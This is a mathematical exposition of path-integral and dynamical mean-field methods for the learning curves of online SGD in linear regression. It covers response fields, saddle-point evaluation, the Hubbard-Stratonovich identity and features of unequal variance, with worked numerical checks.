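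Suppose that training lasts $m$ steps, that $m$ stays fixed as $N$ grows, and that every run starts from the same weight error $e_0$. The generating function of the path $e_1,\dots,e_m$ is

$$Z[j] = \Big\langle \exp\Big(i\sum_{n=1}^{m} j_n\cdot e_n\Big)\Big\rangle ,$$

where the average is over all the examples in all the batches. The vectors $j_n$, called sources, play no part in training. We introduce them so that we can differentiate with respect to them. The mean of weight error $k$ after $n$ steps is $-i\,\partial Z/\partial j_{n,k}$ at $j=0$, and a second derivative gives a mean product of two weight errors. The $i$ in the exponent keeps the exponential's absolute value at one, so the average always exists.

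Take the weight from the earlier example, with an error of 0.5, $\eta=0.1$, $\alpha=1$ and a loss of 1. After one step its error has mean 0.45 and standard deviation 0.1, and for large $N$ it is nearly Gaussian. With a source $j$ on this weight alone,

$$Z(j) = \exp(0.45\,i j - 0.005\,j^2).$$

The first derivative gives back 0.45. The second gives the mean square, 0.2125, which is $0.45^2+0.1^2$.

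One set of examples completely determines the path, and the exponential is a single complex number. The spread of the weights enters only when we average over examples.

### Delta functions and response fields

This average is hard to take directly. After $m$ steps, $e_m$ is the product of $m$ random matrices applied to $e_0$, and each of those matrices is quadratic in the features. We can get around this by treating the weight errors and residuals as free integration variables and imposing the update rule separately. A Dirac delta function $\delta(z)$ does this. It is an infinitely narrow spike at $z=0$ with area one, so that integrating over $z$ keeps only the value $z=0$. With one delta function for each update and one for each residual,

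$$Z[j] = \Big\langle \int \prod_{n=0}^{m-1} de_{n+1}\, \delta\Big(e_{n+1}-e_n+\frac{\eta\sqrt N}{B}\sum_\mu \Delta_n^\mu\psi_n^\mu\Big)\prod_{\mu} d\Delta_n^\mu\,\delta\Big(\Delta_n^\mu-\frac{e_n\cdot\psi_n^\mu}{\sqrt N}\Big)\; e^{\,i\sum_n j_n\cdot e_n}\Big\rangle .$$

So far we have only rewritten the update rule. We keep the residuals as separate variables so that each feature vector appears only to the first power inside each delta function. Substituting the residuals into the updates would bring back products of features.

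We next move the features into an exponent, using the identity

$$\delta(z) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\frac{d\hat z}{2\pi}\,e^{i\hat z z}.$$

Each delta function needs its own new variable. The update at step $n$ has $N$ components, so it needs a vector $\hat e_n$, and each residual needs a number $\hat\Delta_n^\mu$. Leaving out the sources, the exponent is now

$$i\sum_n \hat e_n\cdot(e_{n+1}-e_n) + i\sum_{n,\mu}\hat\Delta_n^\mu\Delta_n^\mu + i\sum_{n,\mu}\psi_n^\mu\cdot\Big(\frac{\eta\sqrt N}{B}\,\Delta_n^\mu\,\hat e_n - \frac{\hat\Delta_n^\mu}{\sqrt N}\,e_n\Big).$$

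Physicists call the hatted variables response fields. To see why, add a small push $h_n$ to the weight error during update $n$. The delta function then contains $-h_n$, and the exponent gains $-i\hat e_n\cdot h_n$. Differentiating with respect to the push gives

$$\frac{\partial\langle e_{l,k}\rangle}{\partial h_{n,k}} = -i\,\langle \hat e_{n,k}\,e_{l,k}\rangle .$$

A correlation between a weight error and a response field therefore measures how much a push at one time changes the weight error at another. For isotropic features and $\eta=0.1$, a push of 0.01 in update $n$ raises the mean of $e_{n+1}$ by 0.01 and the mean of $e_{n+2}$ by 0.009. Dividing by the push gives responses of 1 and 0.9.

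The second field goes back to Martin, Siggia and Rose (1973), in *Statistical Dynamics of Classical Systems*. To use the techniques of quantum field theory on classical random systems, they introduced a field that does not commute with the random variable, so the order of multiplication matters, as it does for position and momentum in quantum mechanics. They obtained closed equations containing only correlations between pairs of points and responses to small disturbances.

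Hertz, Roudi and Sollich (2016) recount in *Path integral methods for the dynamics of stochastic and disordered systems* that Martin, Siggia and Rose had introduced this field more or less by hand. Janssen, De Dominicis and Peliti then found that it follows from writing down the probability of a whole path, as we did above. In *On a Lagrangean for classical field dynamics and renormalization group calculations*, Janssen (1976) started from the path probability and applied the result to a ferromagnet. In *Field Theory Renormalization and Critical Dynamics Above t(c)*, De Dominicis and Peliti (1978) treated helium, antiferromagnets and the liquid-gas transition.

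*Supervised Learning with Restricted Training Sets* (Heimel and Coolen, 2001) adapted De Dominicis's version to a perceptron that learns online from a fixed training set. Bordelon and colleagues used the method for TD learning. Their derivation scales the update by $\eta/\sqrt B$ instead of $\eta\sqrt N/B$, so until they convert it at the end, their $\eta$ equals the one used here divided by $\sqrt\alpha$.

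### Why no logarithm is needed

Before averaging over the examples, we set all the sources to zero and do the integrals in reverse order. The last weight error, $e_m$, appears only in the last update's delta function, so integrating over it gives one. Each residual from the last batch then appears only in its own delta function, so those integrals also give one. Now $e_{m-1}$ appears in only one delta function, and the same steps repeat back to the start. Therefore $Z[0]=1$ for every set of examples.

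This works because the right-hand side of the update contains only the present weights. If it used the new weights, as in $e_{n+1}=e_n-\eta\,e_{n+1}$ for a single weight, the delta function would contain $(1+\eta)\,e_{n+1}-e_n$, and integrating over $e_{n+1}$ would give $1/(1+\eta)$. We would then have to multiply by $1+\eta$, a correction factor called the Jacobian. In continuous time, the Jacobian depends on where we evaluate the forces within each tiny time step. Hertz and colleagues show that it is exactly one if we use the start of the step (the Itô convention), but not if we use the midpoint. SGD computes its gradient at the start of the step, so it needs no correction.

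A comparison with a system in equilibrium shows why the normalisation is useful. In equilibrium, the probability of a state is proportional to $\exp(-\beta H)$, where $H$ is its energy and $1/\beta$ is the temperature. Dividing by the sum of this factor over all states gives the probabilities, but the sum depends on the random data. The average of any observable is then a ratio with a random numerator and denominator. *Dynamical Mean Field Theory, Random Matrices and Learning in High Dimensions* (Bordelon, 2026) describes how physicists handle this by averaging the logarithm of the sum, usually with the replica method.

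In the dynamical calculation, the denominator is $Z[0]$, which is always one. We can therefore average $Z[j]$ itself over the data, and its derivatives are the averages we want. *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) credits De Dominicis with observing that time substitutes for replicas.

These averages describe a single run only if the quantities self-average, which Heimel and Coolen also rely on when they average over training sets.

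The normalisation also fixes some averages in advance. The argument for $Z[0]=1$ still holds if we add pushes $h_n$ to the updates, so all derivatives of $Z[0]$ with respect to the pushes are zero. These derivatives are the averages of products of the $\hat e_n$, so in particular $\langle|\hat e_n|^2\rangle=0$. This would be impossible for an ordinary random variable, since $|\hat e_n|^2$ is a sum of squares of real numbers, but the weighting $e^{i\hat z z}$ is complex, so positive and negative contributions can cancel.

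### Averaging over the examples

The features enter the exponent only through terms of the form $i\,\psi\cdot v$, where

$$v = \frac{\eta\sqrt N}{B}\,\Delta_n^\mu\,\hat e_n - \frac{\hat\Delta_n^\mu}{\sqrt N}\,e_n .$$

Each example occurs in only one term, because no step reuses it. For independent standard Gaussian features, $\langle e^{i\psi\cdot v}\rangle = e^{-|v|^2/2}$, so averaging over one example at step $n$ adds to the exponent

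$$-\frac{\eta^2N}{2B^2}\,(\Delta_n^\mu)^2\,|\hat e_n|^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{2N}\,(\hat\Delta_n^\mu)^2\,|e_n|^2 \;+\; \frac{\eta}{B}\,\Delta_n^\mu\hat\Delta_n^\mu\;\hat e_n\cdot e_n .$$

The examples have disappeared, leaving three terms. We can interpret the two squares using the fact that $e^{-s^2\hat z^2/2}$ is the Fourier transform of a Gaussian with variance $s^2$. The term with $|\hat e_n|^2$ represents Gaussian noise in the weight update, which is larger when the residuals are larger. The term with $(\hat\Delta_n^\mu)^2$ makes the residual a Gaussian variable with variance $|e_n|^2/N$, as expected for a sum of many small random contributions.

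The cross term arises because the same feature vector determines both the residual and the direction of the update. When the prediction is too low, the update moves the weights along $\psi$ in the direction that raises the prediction. This correlation moves the weights towards the target on average, and without the cross term the equations would describe only random fluctuations in the weights.

The Gaussian formula is exact here, but other features can give the same result. Heimel and Coolen's inputs are $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, so the average over one component is $\cos v_k$, whose logarithm is $-v_k^2/2 - v_k^4/12-\cdots$. Each $v_k$ is of order $1/\sqrt N$. Over all $N$ components and $B$ examples, the quadratic terms sum to order $N$ and the quartic terms to order one, so only the quadratic terms matter for large $N$.

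With a fixed training set, the same $\psi^\mu$ would appear at many steps, so we would have to add the corresponding vectors $v$ before squaring, and the square would contain products of weights from different steps. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2026) carry out this calculation for linear regression in *Disordered Dynamics in High Dimensions*, using order parameters that depend on pairs of times. When each step uses fresh examples, the only products are between weights from the same step.

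### Order parameters and their conjugates

The integral is still too complicated to evaluate directly. With 1,000 features and 1,000 examples per batch, the first of the three terms alone contains a million products $(\Delta_n^\mu)^2\hat e_{n,k}^2$ at each step, and they connect every example with every weight. But in each product the weight part and the example part are separate factors, so the sum over all the products is the product of two sums. This suggests defining

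$$Q_n = \frac1B\sum_{\mu=1}^B(\Delta_n^\mu)^2, \qquad C_n = \frac{|e_n|^2}{N}, \qquad D_n = -\frac{i}{N}\,\hat e_n\cdot e_n .$$

$Q_n$ is the mean squared residual on the current batch, and $C_n$ is the mean squared weight error, which for isotropic features equals the test loss. $D_n$ has the form of a response, measuring how a push during update $n$ affects the weight error $e_n$. Such a push first affects $e_{n+1}$, so we expect $D_n$ to average to zero. We can't drop it yet because it takes nonzero values inside the integral.

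Once we sum over the batch, the three terms become simpler:

| Term at step $n$ | The same term with an order parameter |
|---|---|
| $-\frac{\eta^2N}{2B^2}\,\lvert\hat e_n\rvert^2\sum_\mu(\Delta_n^\mu)^2$ | $-\frac{\eta^2}{2\alpha}\,Q_n\,\lvert\hat e_n\rvert^2$ |
| $-\frac{1}{2N}\,\lvert e_n\rvert^2\sum_\mu(\hat\Delta_n^\mu)^2$ | $-\frac12\,C_n\sum_\mu(\hat\Delta_n^\mu)^2$ |
| $\frac{\eta}{B}\,(\hat e_n\cdot e_n)\sum_\mu\Delta_n^\mu\hat\Delta_n^\mu$ | $\frac{i\eta}{\alpha}\,D_n\sum_\mu\Delta_n^\mu\hat\Delta_n^\mu$ |

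Every term in the right-hand column is an order parameter multiplied by a sum over weights alone or over examples alone. The first row gives each weight a noise variance of $\eta^2Q_n/\alpha$, which agrees with the earlier estimate.

For this to help, we must treat $Q_n$, $C_n$ and $D_n$ as integration variables in their own right. Their definitions then become constraints, which we impose as before, with delta functions. For $Q_n$, we multiply the integrand by

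$$1 = B\int dQ_n\;\delta\Big(BQ_n-\sum_\mu(\Delta_n^\mu)^2\Big) = B\int\frac{dQ_n\,d\hat Q_n}{4\pi i}\,\exp\Big(\frac B2\,Q_n\hat Q_n-\frac12\,\hat Q_n\sum_\mu(\Delta_n^\mu)^2\Big).$$

The new variable $\hat Q_n$, the conjugate of $Q_n$, runs along the imaginary axis, which removes the $i$ from the exponent. The factor of one half is for convenience. We treat $C_n$ the same way, with a conjugate $\hat C_n$ and the exponent $\frac N2C_n\hat C_n-\frac12\hat C_n|e_n|^2$. $D_n$ is imaginary because $\hat e_n$ and $e_n$ are real, so we use a real conjugate $\hat D_n$, which gives the exponent $-ND_n\hat D_n-i\hat D_n\,\hat e_n\cdot e_n$.

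We have some freedom in choosing the order parameters. Heimel and Coolen also define an average for the product of two response fields, then use the normalisation to show that it is zero. We don't need this average because $Q_n$ already multiplies $|\hat e_n|^2$.

### The action

With the order parameters held fixed, no term in the exponent links one weight to another or one example to another. The integral over all the weights therefore splits into $N$ separate integrals, one for each weight, and the integral over all the residuals splits into $B$ integrals for each step. Collecting everything, we get

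$$Z[j]\;\propto\;\int \prod_{n=0}^{m-1} dQ_n\,d\hat Q_n\,dC_n\,d\hat C_n\,dD_n\,d\hat D_n\;\; e^{\,N S},$$

$$S = \sum_{n=0}^{m-1}\Big[\frac\alpha2\,Q_n\hat Q_n+\frac12\,C_n\hat C_n-D_n\hat D_n+\alpha\ln\zeta_n\Big]+\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^N\ln z_k .$$

Physicists call $S$ the action. Its first three terms come from the constraints. The factor $\zeta_n$ is the integral for a single example at step $n$,

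$$\zeta_n = \int\frac{d\Delta\,d\hat\Delta}{2\pi}\exp\Big(i\hat\Delta\Delta-\frac12C_n\hat\Delta^2+\frac{i\eta}{\alpha}D_n\Delta\hat\Delta-\frac12\hat Q_n\Delta^2\Big) = \Big[\Big(1+\frac{\eta D_n}{\alpha}\Big)^2+C_n\hat Q_n\Big]^{-1/2},$$

and $z_k$ is the integral over the whole path of weight $k$,

$$z_k = \int\prod_{n=0}^{m-1}\frac{de_{n+1}\,d\hat e_n}{2\pi}\exp\sum_{n=0}^{m-1}\Big[i\hat e_n(e_{n+1}-e_n)-\frac{\eta^2}{2\alpha}Q_n\hat e_n^2-\frac12\hat C_ne_n^2-i\hat D_n\hat e_ne_n+i\,j_{n+1}e_{n+1}\Big].$$

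In this last formula, $e_n$, $\hat e_n$ and $j_n$ stand for component $k$ of the corresponding vectors. The examples give a separate factor for each step because every batch is new. The integral for a weight does not factor over steps, because each update starts from the previous weight error.

For 1,000 features, 1,000 examples per batch and ten steps, we began with 40,000 integration variables: ten values for each weight error and each residual, plus an equal number of response fields. The difficult part of the problem is now an outer integral over only 60 variables, a number that does not depend on $N$. *Exact solution of Dynamical Mean-Field Theory for a linear system* (2024) follows the same steps for a linear system with annealed disorder, in which the random couplings change over time, and also ends with a problem whose components no longer interact.

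The action is of order one because, at each step, the exponent contains $N$ contributions from weights and $B=\alpha N$ from examples, each of order one. This counting would fail with one example per step, so Heimel and Coolen group a number of updates proportional to $N$ into one time step. The proportionality sign in front of the integral absorbs powers of $N$ and $B$ from the constraints. These factors grow much more slowly than an exponential in $N$, so they do not affect which values of the order parameters dominate the integral.

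We can check the result against the example at the start of the section. Take a single step, with a source $j$ on one weight whose initial error is $e_0$. Integrating over $e_1$ forces $\hat e_0$ to equal $-j$, and the weight's integral becomes

$$z = \exp\Big(i j\,(1+\hat D_0)\,e_0-\frac{\eta^2}{2\alpha}\,Q_0\,j^2\Big),$$

apart from a factor that involves $\hat C_0$ and does not depend on $j$. For $e_0=0.5$, $\eta=0.1$ and $\alpha=1$, this equals the earlier $\exp(0.45\,ij-0.005\,j^2)$ if $Q_0=1$ and $\hat D_0=-0.1$. In other words, the mean squared residual must equal the test loss, and $\hat D_0$ must equal minus the step size. The integral runs over all values of $Q_0$ and $\hat D_0$, but the factor of $N$ in the exponent makes a single point dominate when the model is large. The source does not move that point, since it changes only one of the $N$ terms $\ln z_k$.

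## The saddle point and the Hubbard-Stratonovich step

When $N$ is large, we can evaluate the integral over the order parameters using only the neighbourhood of one point. A one-dimensional integral shows how this works and how accurate it is.

### Steepest descent in one variable

The factorial of $N$ is the integral of $e^{-u}u^N$ over positive $u$. Substituting $u=Nv$ gives

$$N! = N^{N+1}\int_0^\infty e^{-Nf(v)}\,dv,\qquad f(v)=v-\ln v .$$

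The function $f$ has its minimum at $v=1$, where $f=1$ and $f''=1$. At $v=1.3$ it is higher by only 0.038, but the exponent multiplies this difference by $N$. The integrand at $v=1.3$ is 69% of its peak value for $N=10$, 2% for $N=100$ and less than $10^{-16}$ of it for $N=1{,}000$. For large $N$ we can therefore replace $f$ by the parabola $1+\frac12(v-1)^2$ that fits it near the minimum. The integral becomes Gaussian, and the result is Stirling's formula,

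$$N!\approx\sqrt{2\pi N}\;N^Ne^{-N}.$$

For $N=10$ the formula gives 3,598,696, which is 0.8% below the exact value of 3,628,800. *Asymptotics of integrals* (Garrett, 2012) shows that the relative error shrinks as $1/N$.

We can also treat $e^{-Nf(v)}$ as an unnormalised probability density for $v$. Its mean is $1+1/N$ and its standard deviation is close to $1/\sqrt N$, so for large $N$ the average of any smooth function $g(v)$ is nearly $g(1)$. Bordelon and Pehlevan find that the order parameters behave in the same way, fluctuating by about $1/\sqrt N$ around the dominant point, with a mean that differs from it by about $1/N$.

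However, the conjugate variables, such as $\hat Q_n$, run along the imaginary axis, where exponentials oscillate. Contributions from neighbouring points cancel unless the phase is stationary too, so the whole complex derivative must vanish. As the lecture notes *The saddle-point method* explain, the magnitude of the integrand near such a point has a maximum in one direction and a minimum in the perpendicular direction, like a saddle. We can move the path of integration as long as it crosses no singularity, so we take it through the saddle point in the direction in which the integrand falls off fastest.

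The notes use this to calculate binomial coefficients. For even $N$, the number of ways to choose half of $N$ objects is

$$\binom{N}{N/2}=\oint\frac{dz}{2\pi i\,z}\;\exp N\big[\ln(1+z)-\tfrac12\ln z\big],$$

where the path circles the origin. The saddle is at $z=1$. The exponent is smallest there along the real axis and largest there along the vertical line that crosses it, so the path goes through vertically. The result is $2^N\sqrt{2/(\pi N)}$, which is 258 for $N=10$. The exact value is 252.

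### Varying the action

The action $S$ from the previous section depends on six order parameters at each step. We find its saddle point by setting the derivative of $S$ with respect to each parameter to zero. We write $g_n=(1+\eta D_n/\alpha)^2+C_n\hat Q_n$. The single-example integral is then $\zeta_n=g_n^{-1/2}$, and the six conditions are as follows.

| Derivative with respect to | Condition |
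|---|---|
| $\hat Q_n$ | $Q_n = C_n/g_n$ |
| $C_n$ | $\hat C_n = \alpha\,\hat Q_n/g_n$ |
| $D_n$ | $\hat D_n = -\eta\,(1+\eta D_n/\alpha)/g_n$ |
| $Q_n$ | $\hat Q_n = \frac{\eta^2}{\alpha^2N}\sum_k\langle\hat e_{n,k}^2\rangle$ |
| $\hat C_n$ | $C_n = \frac1N\sum_k\langle e_{n,k}^2\rangle$ |
| $\hat D_n$ | $D_n = -\frac iN\sum_k\langle\hat e_{n,k}\,e_{n,k}\rangle$ |

The angle brackets denote averages under the weighting inside the single-weight integral $z_k$, with all sources set to zero. These averages depend on the order parameters at every step, so the equations look heavily coupled, but they are easy to solve if we start from the last step and work backwards.

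The final weight error $e_m$ appears in $z_k$ only in the term $i\hat e_{m-1}e_m$. Integrating over it gives a delta function that sets $\hat e_{m-1}$ to zero. Both averages that contain $\hat e_{m-1}$ then vanish, so $\hat Q_{m-1}=0$ and $D_{m-1}=0$. The condition for $\hat C_{m-1}$ makes it zero as well. This removes every term with $e_{m-1}$ except $i\hat e_{m-2}e_{m-1}$, and we can repeat the argument for the step before. Continuing to the start of training, we find for every $n$

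$$D_n=\hat Q_n=\hat C_n=0,\qquad g_n=1,\qquad Q_n=C_n,\qquad \hat D_n=-\eta .$$

There is no other solution. Every term of $S$ is zero at this point, so $e^{NS}=1$, which agrees with the normalisation $Z[0]=1$. The mean squared residual equals the test loss and $\hat D_0$ equals minus the step size, as the single-step check required.

$D_n$ vanishes by causality, because a push during update $n$ comes too late to affect $e_n$. Helias and Dahmen (2019), in *Statistical field theory for neural networks*, point out that in continuous time this equal-time response is zero only under the Itô convention. $\hat Q_n$ vanishes because normalisation makes any average containing only response fields zero. This doesn't require a linear model, and *Functional renormalization group for multilinear disordered Langevin dynamics II* (2022) gives a short proof for random systems with nonlinear forces.

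Later weight errors respond to the push, but these responses don't enter the action when every batch is new, because no later batch contains an example already used to update the weights. They would enter if examples were reused.

Although $D_n$ is zero, its conjugate $\hat D_n$ is not, and it supplies the average motion towards the target. Differentiating $S$ with respect to $D_n$ gives $\hat D_n=i\eta\langle\Delta_n\hat\Delta_n\rangle$. By the rule for response fields, $-i\langle\hat\Delta_n\Delta_n\rangle$ is the change in a residual when we push it by one unit. This change is one, so $\hat D_n=-\eta$. The terms linear in $\hat e_n$ in the exponent of $z_k$ then combine into $i\hat e_n\big[e_{n+1}-(1-\eta)e_n\big]$, so the drift is $-\eta e_n$.

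### The Hubbard-Stratonovich identity

With the order parameters at their saddle-point values and no sources, the integral for one weight is

$$z=\int\prod_{n=0}^{m-1}\frac{de_{n+1}\,d\hat e_n}{2\pi}\,\exp\sum_{n=0}^{m-1}\Big\{i\hat e_n\big[e_{n+1}-(1-\eta)e_n\big]-\frac{\eta^2Q_n}{2\alpha}\,\hat e_n^2\Big\}.$$

If the quadratic term were absent, integrating over $\hat e_n$ would give a delta function that imposes $e_{n+1}=(1-\eta)e_n$, which is learning without noise. The Hubbard-Stratonovich identity turns the quadratic term into a linear one, so that we still get a delta function. For $a\ge0$, real $x$ and a standard Gaussian variable $z$,

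$$e^{-ax^2/2}=\mathbb E\,e^{\,i\sqrt a\,x z}.$$

To prove it, write $b=\sqrt a\,x$ and complete the square:

$$\mathbb E\,e^{ibz}=\int\frac{dz}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-z^2/2+ibz}=e^{-b^2/2}\int\frac{dz}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-(z-ib)^2/2}=e^{-b^2/2}.$$

For $a=x=1$, for example, the identity states that the cosine of a standard Gaussian variable averages $e^{-1/2}\approx0.607$. (The sine averages zero by symmetry.)

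We apply the identity once for each weight and step, with $x=\hat e_n$ and $a=\eta^2Q_n/\alpha$, and define $u_n=-\sqrt a\,z$. The minus sign is harmless because $z$ and $-z$ have the same distribution. The exponent is now linear in $\hat e_n$, and

$$\int\frac{d\hat e_n}{2\pi}\,e^{\,i\hat e_n[e_{n+1}-(1-\eta)e_n-u_n]}=\delta\big(e_{n+1}-(1-\eta)e_n-u_n\big).$$

The delta function imposes a new update rule for a single weight,

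$$e_{n+1}=(1-\eta)\,e_n+u_n,\qquad u_n\sim\mathcal N\Big(0,\frac{\eta^2}{\alpha}Q_n\Big),\qquad Q_n=C_n .$$

The noise is independent across steps and weights. The other weights and all the examples affect any given weight only through one number per step, $Q_n$.

We could also integrate over $\hat e_n$ directly, without the identity. This gives a Gaussian density for $e_{n+1}$ with mean $(1-\eta)e_n$ and variance $\eta^2Q_n/\alpha$, which describes the same process. The advantage of the identity is that it produces an update rule we can read and simulate, even when the quadratic terms couple response fields from different times.

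Ruslan Stratonovich introduced the identity in 1957, and *Calculation of partition functions* (Hubbard, 1959) popularised it. Both used it for a different purpose, to separate interacting particles. Suppose two spins $s_1$ and $s_2$, each $+1$ or $-1$, have joint states with weight $\exp\big[\frac a2(s_1+s_2)^2\big]$. The square contains the product $s_1s_2$, so we can't sum over each spin separately. With a positive square, the identity is $e^{ax^2/2}=\mathbb E\,e^{\sqrt a\,xz}$, which replaces the interaction with a random field $z$ that acts on both spins. For a given $z$, summing over each spin gives a factor $2\cosh(\sqrt a\,z)$, and averaging the product of the two factors over $z$ gives $2+2e^{2a}$, the same as adding up the four states. The same method turns a sum over the $2^{100}$ states of 100 spins into a one-dimensional integral.

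When we use the Hubbard-Stratonovich identity to decouple interacting particles, all the particles share one field, and we must still integrate over it at the end, often by steepest descent. In the learning problem, the order parameters have already separated the weights before we use the identity. Each weight has its own Gaussian variable at every step, which represents the sampling noise.

### Checking the single-weight process

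To recover the learning curve, square the new update rule and average. The cross term vanishes because $u_n$ is independent of $e_n$, so

$$\langle e_{n+1}^2\rangle=(1-\eta)^2\langle e_n^2\rangle+\frac{\eta^2}{\alpha}\,Q_n .$$

Averaging over all the weights and using $Q_n=C_n$ gives $C_{n+1}=\big[(1-\eta)^2+\eta^2/\alpha\big]C_n$, the same factor that direct averaging gave for isotropic features. This also resolves a discrepancy in the TD calculation of Bordelon and colleagues. Their final formula divides the noise by $\alpha^2$, but their preceding equation divides it by $\alpha$ once we change the step size as they prescribe. Dividing by $\alpha$ is correct because the variance of an average over $B$ episodes falls as $1/B$. The two versions differ by a factor of ten at $\alpha=0.1$.

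A more direct argument shows where the drift and the noise come from. The change in weight $k$ is $-\frac{\eta\sqrt N}{B}\sum_\mu\Delta^\mu\psi^\mu_k$. Each residual contains a small contribution from weight $k$, $e_k\psi^\mu_k/\sqrt N$. Multiplied by $\psi^\mu_k$ and averaged over the batch, these contributions add up to the drift, $-\eta e_k$. The rest of each residual is independent of $\psi^\mu_k$, so it contributes the noise, a sum of $B$ random terms with total variance $\eta^2Q_n/\alpha$. Bordelon and Pehlevan call this kind of reasoning the cavity method and use it alongside the path integral. They add one variable to a large system, then work out how the system affects it and how it affects itself through the system.

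The delta functions, the response fields, the average over the examples and the Hubbard-Stratonovich identity are all exact for Gaussian features at any $N$. The approximation is the saddle point, which replaces each fluctuating order parameter with a single value. For example, the mean squared residual in a batch of 1,000 examples typically differs from the test loss by about 4.5%. The same deviation affects every weight in the run, so the weights of a finite model are not quite independent.

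The saddle point also changes the average slightly. For isotropic features, the exact covariance matrix of the noise in the weight update is

$$\frac{\eta^2}{B}\Big(|e_n|^2\,I+e_n e_n^\top\Big).$$

The single-weight process keeps $|e_n|^2I$, which gives every weight the variance $\eta^2C_n/\alpha$. It omits $e_ne_n^\top$, which adds noise along one of the $N$ directions. The exact loss factor is therefore larger by $\eta^2/B$. With $\eta=0.1$, 1,000 features and 1,000 examples, the exact factor is 0.82001 instead of 0.82, and the predicted loss is about 0.1% too low after 100 steps. Bordelon and colleagues identify the corresponding term for TD learning, and omitting it made no significant difference to the learning curves in their experiments.

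### A batch of one

A batch with a single example is a harder test, because the derivation assumed that $B$ grows with $N$. The update moves the weights along one random vector $\psi$, by an amount proportional to one residual $\Delta$. With the step size $\eta=\eta_0/N$, weight $k$ changes by $-\eta_0\Delta\psi_k/\sqrt N$.

This noise is neither independent across weights nor Gaussian. Its squared length is close to $\eta_0^2\Delta^2$, which varies from example to example. $\Delta^2$ is below a quarter of its average for 38% of examples and more than four times its average for 5%. In the single-weight process, the squared length of the noise is almost exactly $\eta_0^2C$ every time. The noise in each individual weight is also non-Gaussian. For large $N$, $\Delta\psi_k$ is a product of two independent Gaussian variables, so its fourth moment is nine times its squared variance, compared with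 three times for a Gaussian variable.

Even so, the predicted loss is right. Setting $\alpha=1/N$ in the single-weight process gives a loss factor of

$$1-\frac{2\eta_0-\eta_0^2}{N}+\frac{\eta_0^2}{N^2},$$

and the exact factor differs only in having $2\eta_0^2$ in the last term. For 1,000 features and $\eta_0=1$, the two predictions are 0.1% apart after 1,000 examples. The agreement arises because the average change in $|e|^2$ depends only on the mean and covariance of the update, and the Gaussian noise has nearly the right covariance. The distribution of each weight improves with time too. After a number of updates proportional to $N$, its noise is a sum of many small, nearly uncorrelated contributions, which is approximately Gaussian.

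Bordelon and colleagues likewise found that their theory accurately predicts TD loss curves down to $B=1$. They also report that small batches make the value error much noisier, so a single run may follow the predicted curve less closely.

### What direct averaging cannot do

For isotropic features, direct averaging gives both the learning curve and the mean of each weight error, $(1-\eta)^ne_0$. Together they split the loss into the initial error that the average step has yet to remove and the part due to noise. With $\alpha=0.1$ and the best step size, $\eta=1/11$, the loss after ten steps is 0.386 of its starting value, of which 0.149 is leftover initial error and 0.237 is noise. If we trained ten models on separate streams of examples and averaged their weights, the noise would fall to a tenth and the loss to 0.172. Bordelon and Pehlevan do a similar calculation for averages of models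 trained on separate fixed data sets.

The single-weight process adds the full distribution. Each weight error is Gaussian, with mean $(1-\eta)^ne_0$ and variance

$$C_0\Big\{\Big[(1-\eta)^2+\frac{\eta^2}{\alpha}\Big]^n-(1-\eta)^{2n}\Big\}.$$

If every weight error starts at 1 in the same example, then after ten steps the errors have a mean of 0.386 and a standard deviation of 0.487, and about 21% of the weights have overshot their targets. Calculating that percentage requires the shape of the distribution as well as its mean and mean square.

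The method becomes more valuable when direct averaging does not close. With a fixed training set, the covariance matrix $S$ of the examples is the same at every step, and the weights come to depend on it. The change in $|e|^2$ then depends on $e^\top Se$, whose change depends on $e^\top S^2e$, and so on without end. The path integral still leads to a process for one variable. In Bordelon and Pehlevan's simplest example, a fixed random symmetric matrix couples $N$ variables, and the typical variable $h$ obeys

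$$\frac{dh}{dt}=u(t)+\int_0^t R(t,t')\,h(t')\,dt'.$$

The Hubbard-Stratonovich identity again introduces the Gaussian noise $u$, which is now correlated across time because the matrix never changes. The integral is a memory term that weights earlier values by the response function $R$.

Nonlinear systems cause a similar problem for direct averaging. *Microbiome association diversity reflects proximity to the edge of instability* (Calvo, Roig and colleagues, 2026) models a community of microbes in which each species limits its own growth and interacts at random with many others. The equation for the mean abundance contains the mean of its square, whose equation contains the mean of its cube. Dynamical mean-field theory instead gives an equation for one representative species, with Gaussian noise in place of the interactions. The covariance of this noise depends on the correlations of that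 species' own abundance, so the two must be consistent. In the stable phase of the model, the noise vanishes as the number of species grows, and each species fluctuates as if it did not interact with the others. This explains why models without interactions could reproduce many of the single-species patterns in microbiome data.

A nonlinear process of this kind is generally not Gaussian, so its mean and covariance no longer determine it. Bordelon and Pehlevan note that one can still solve it numerically by simulating many copies of the single variable and estimating the required averages from them.

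## Features of unequal variance and power-law spectra

When features have unequal variances, the length of the weight error $e$ is not enough to predict the loss, because its average change depends on $e^\top\Sigma e$. The change in $e^\top\Sigma e$ depends in turn on $e^\top\Sigma^2e$, and so on. This chain ends early only if $\Sigma$ has few distinct eigenvalues. If it has two, for example, $e^\top e$ and $e^\top\Sigma e$ determine all the later quantities. For real features, the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ are usually all different, so we need another way to simplify the problem.

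### One error for each direction

We can follow each eigendirection separately. Let $c_k=\langle(u_k\cdot e_n)^2\rangle/N$ be the squared error along $u_k$, averaged over runs, so that the average loss is $L=\sum_k\lambda_kc_k$. In one step, the error along $u_k$ changes by $-\eta$ times the batch average of $\phi_kr$, where $\phi_k=u_k\cdot\psi$ and $r=\psi\cdot e_n$. For Gaussian features, $\phi_k$ and $r$ are jointly Gaussian. Their product has mean $\lambda_k(u_k\cdot e_n)$ and variance $\lambda_k\langle r^2\rangle+\lambda_k^2(u_k\cdot e_n)^2$, and averaging over $B$ examples divides the variance by $B$. Adding the squared mean of the new error to its variance gives

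$$c_k\;\to\;(1-\eta\lambda_k)^2c_k+\frac{\eta^2}{B}\big(\lambda_k^2c_k+\lambda_kL\big).$$

Bordelon and Pehlevan derived this recursion, which is exact for Gaussian features at any $N$ and $B$. When all the eigenvalues are 1, summing over $k$ gives back the isotropic result.

The term with $L$ couples the directions. Suppose half of them have variance 1.9 and half 0.1, with $\alpha=1$, $\eta=0.2$ and an equal initial error in every direction. If the loss starts at 1, it falls to 0.039 after ten steps, compared with 0.033 for an infinite batch. The high-variance half contributes 0.005 of the 0.039, but would contribute less than 0.0001 with an infinite batch. The low-variance directions are still mostly unlearned, so the residuals remain large and keep adding noise to the high-variance weights, which had nearly reached their targets.

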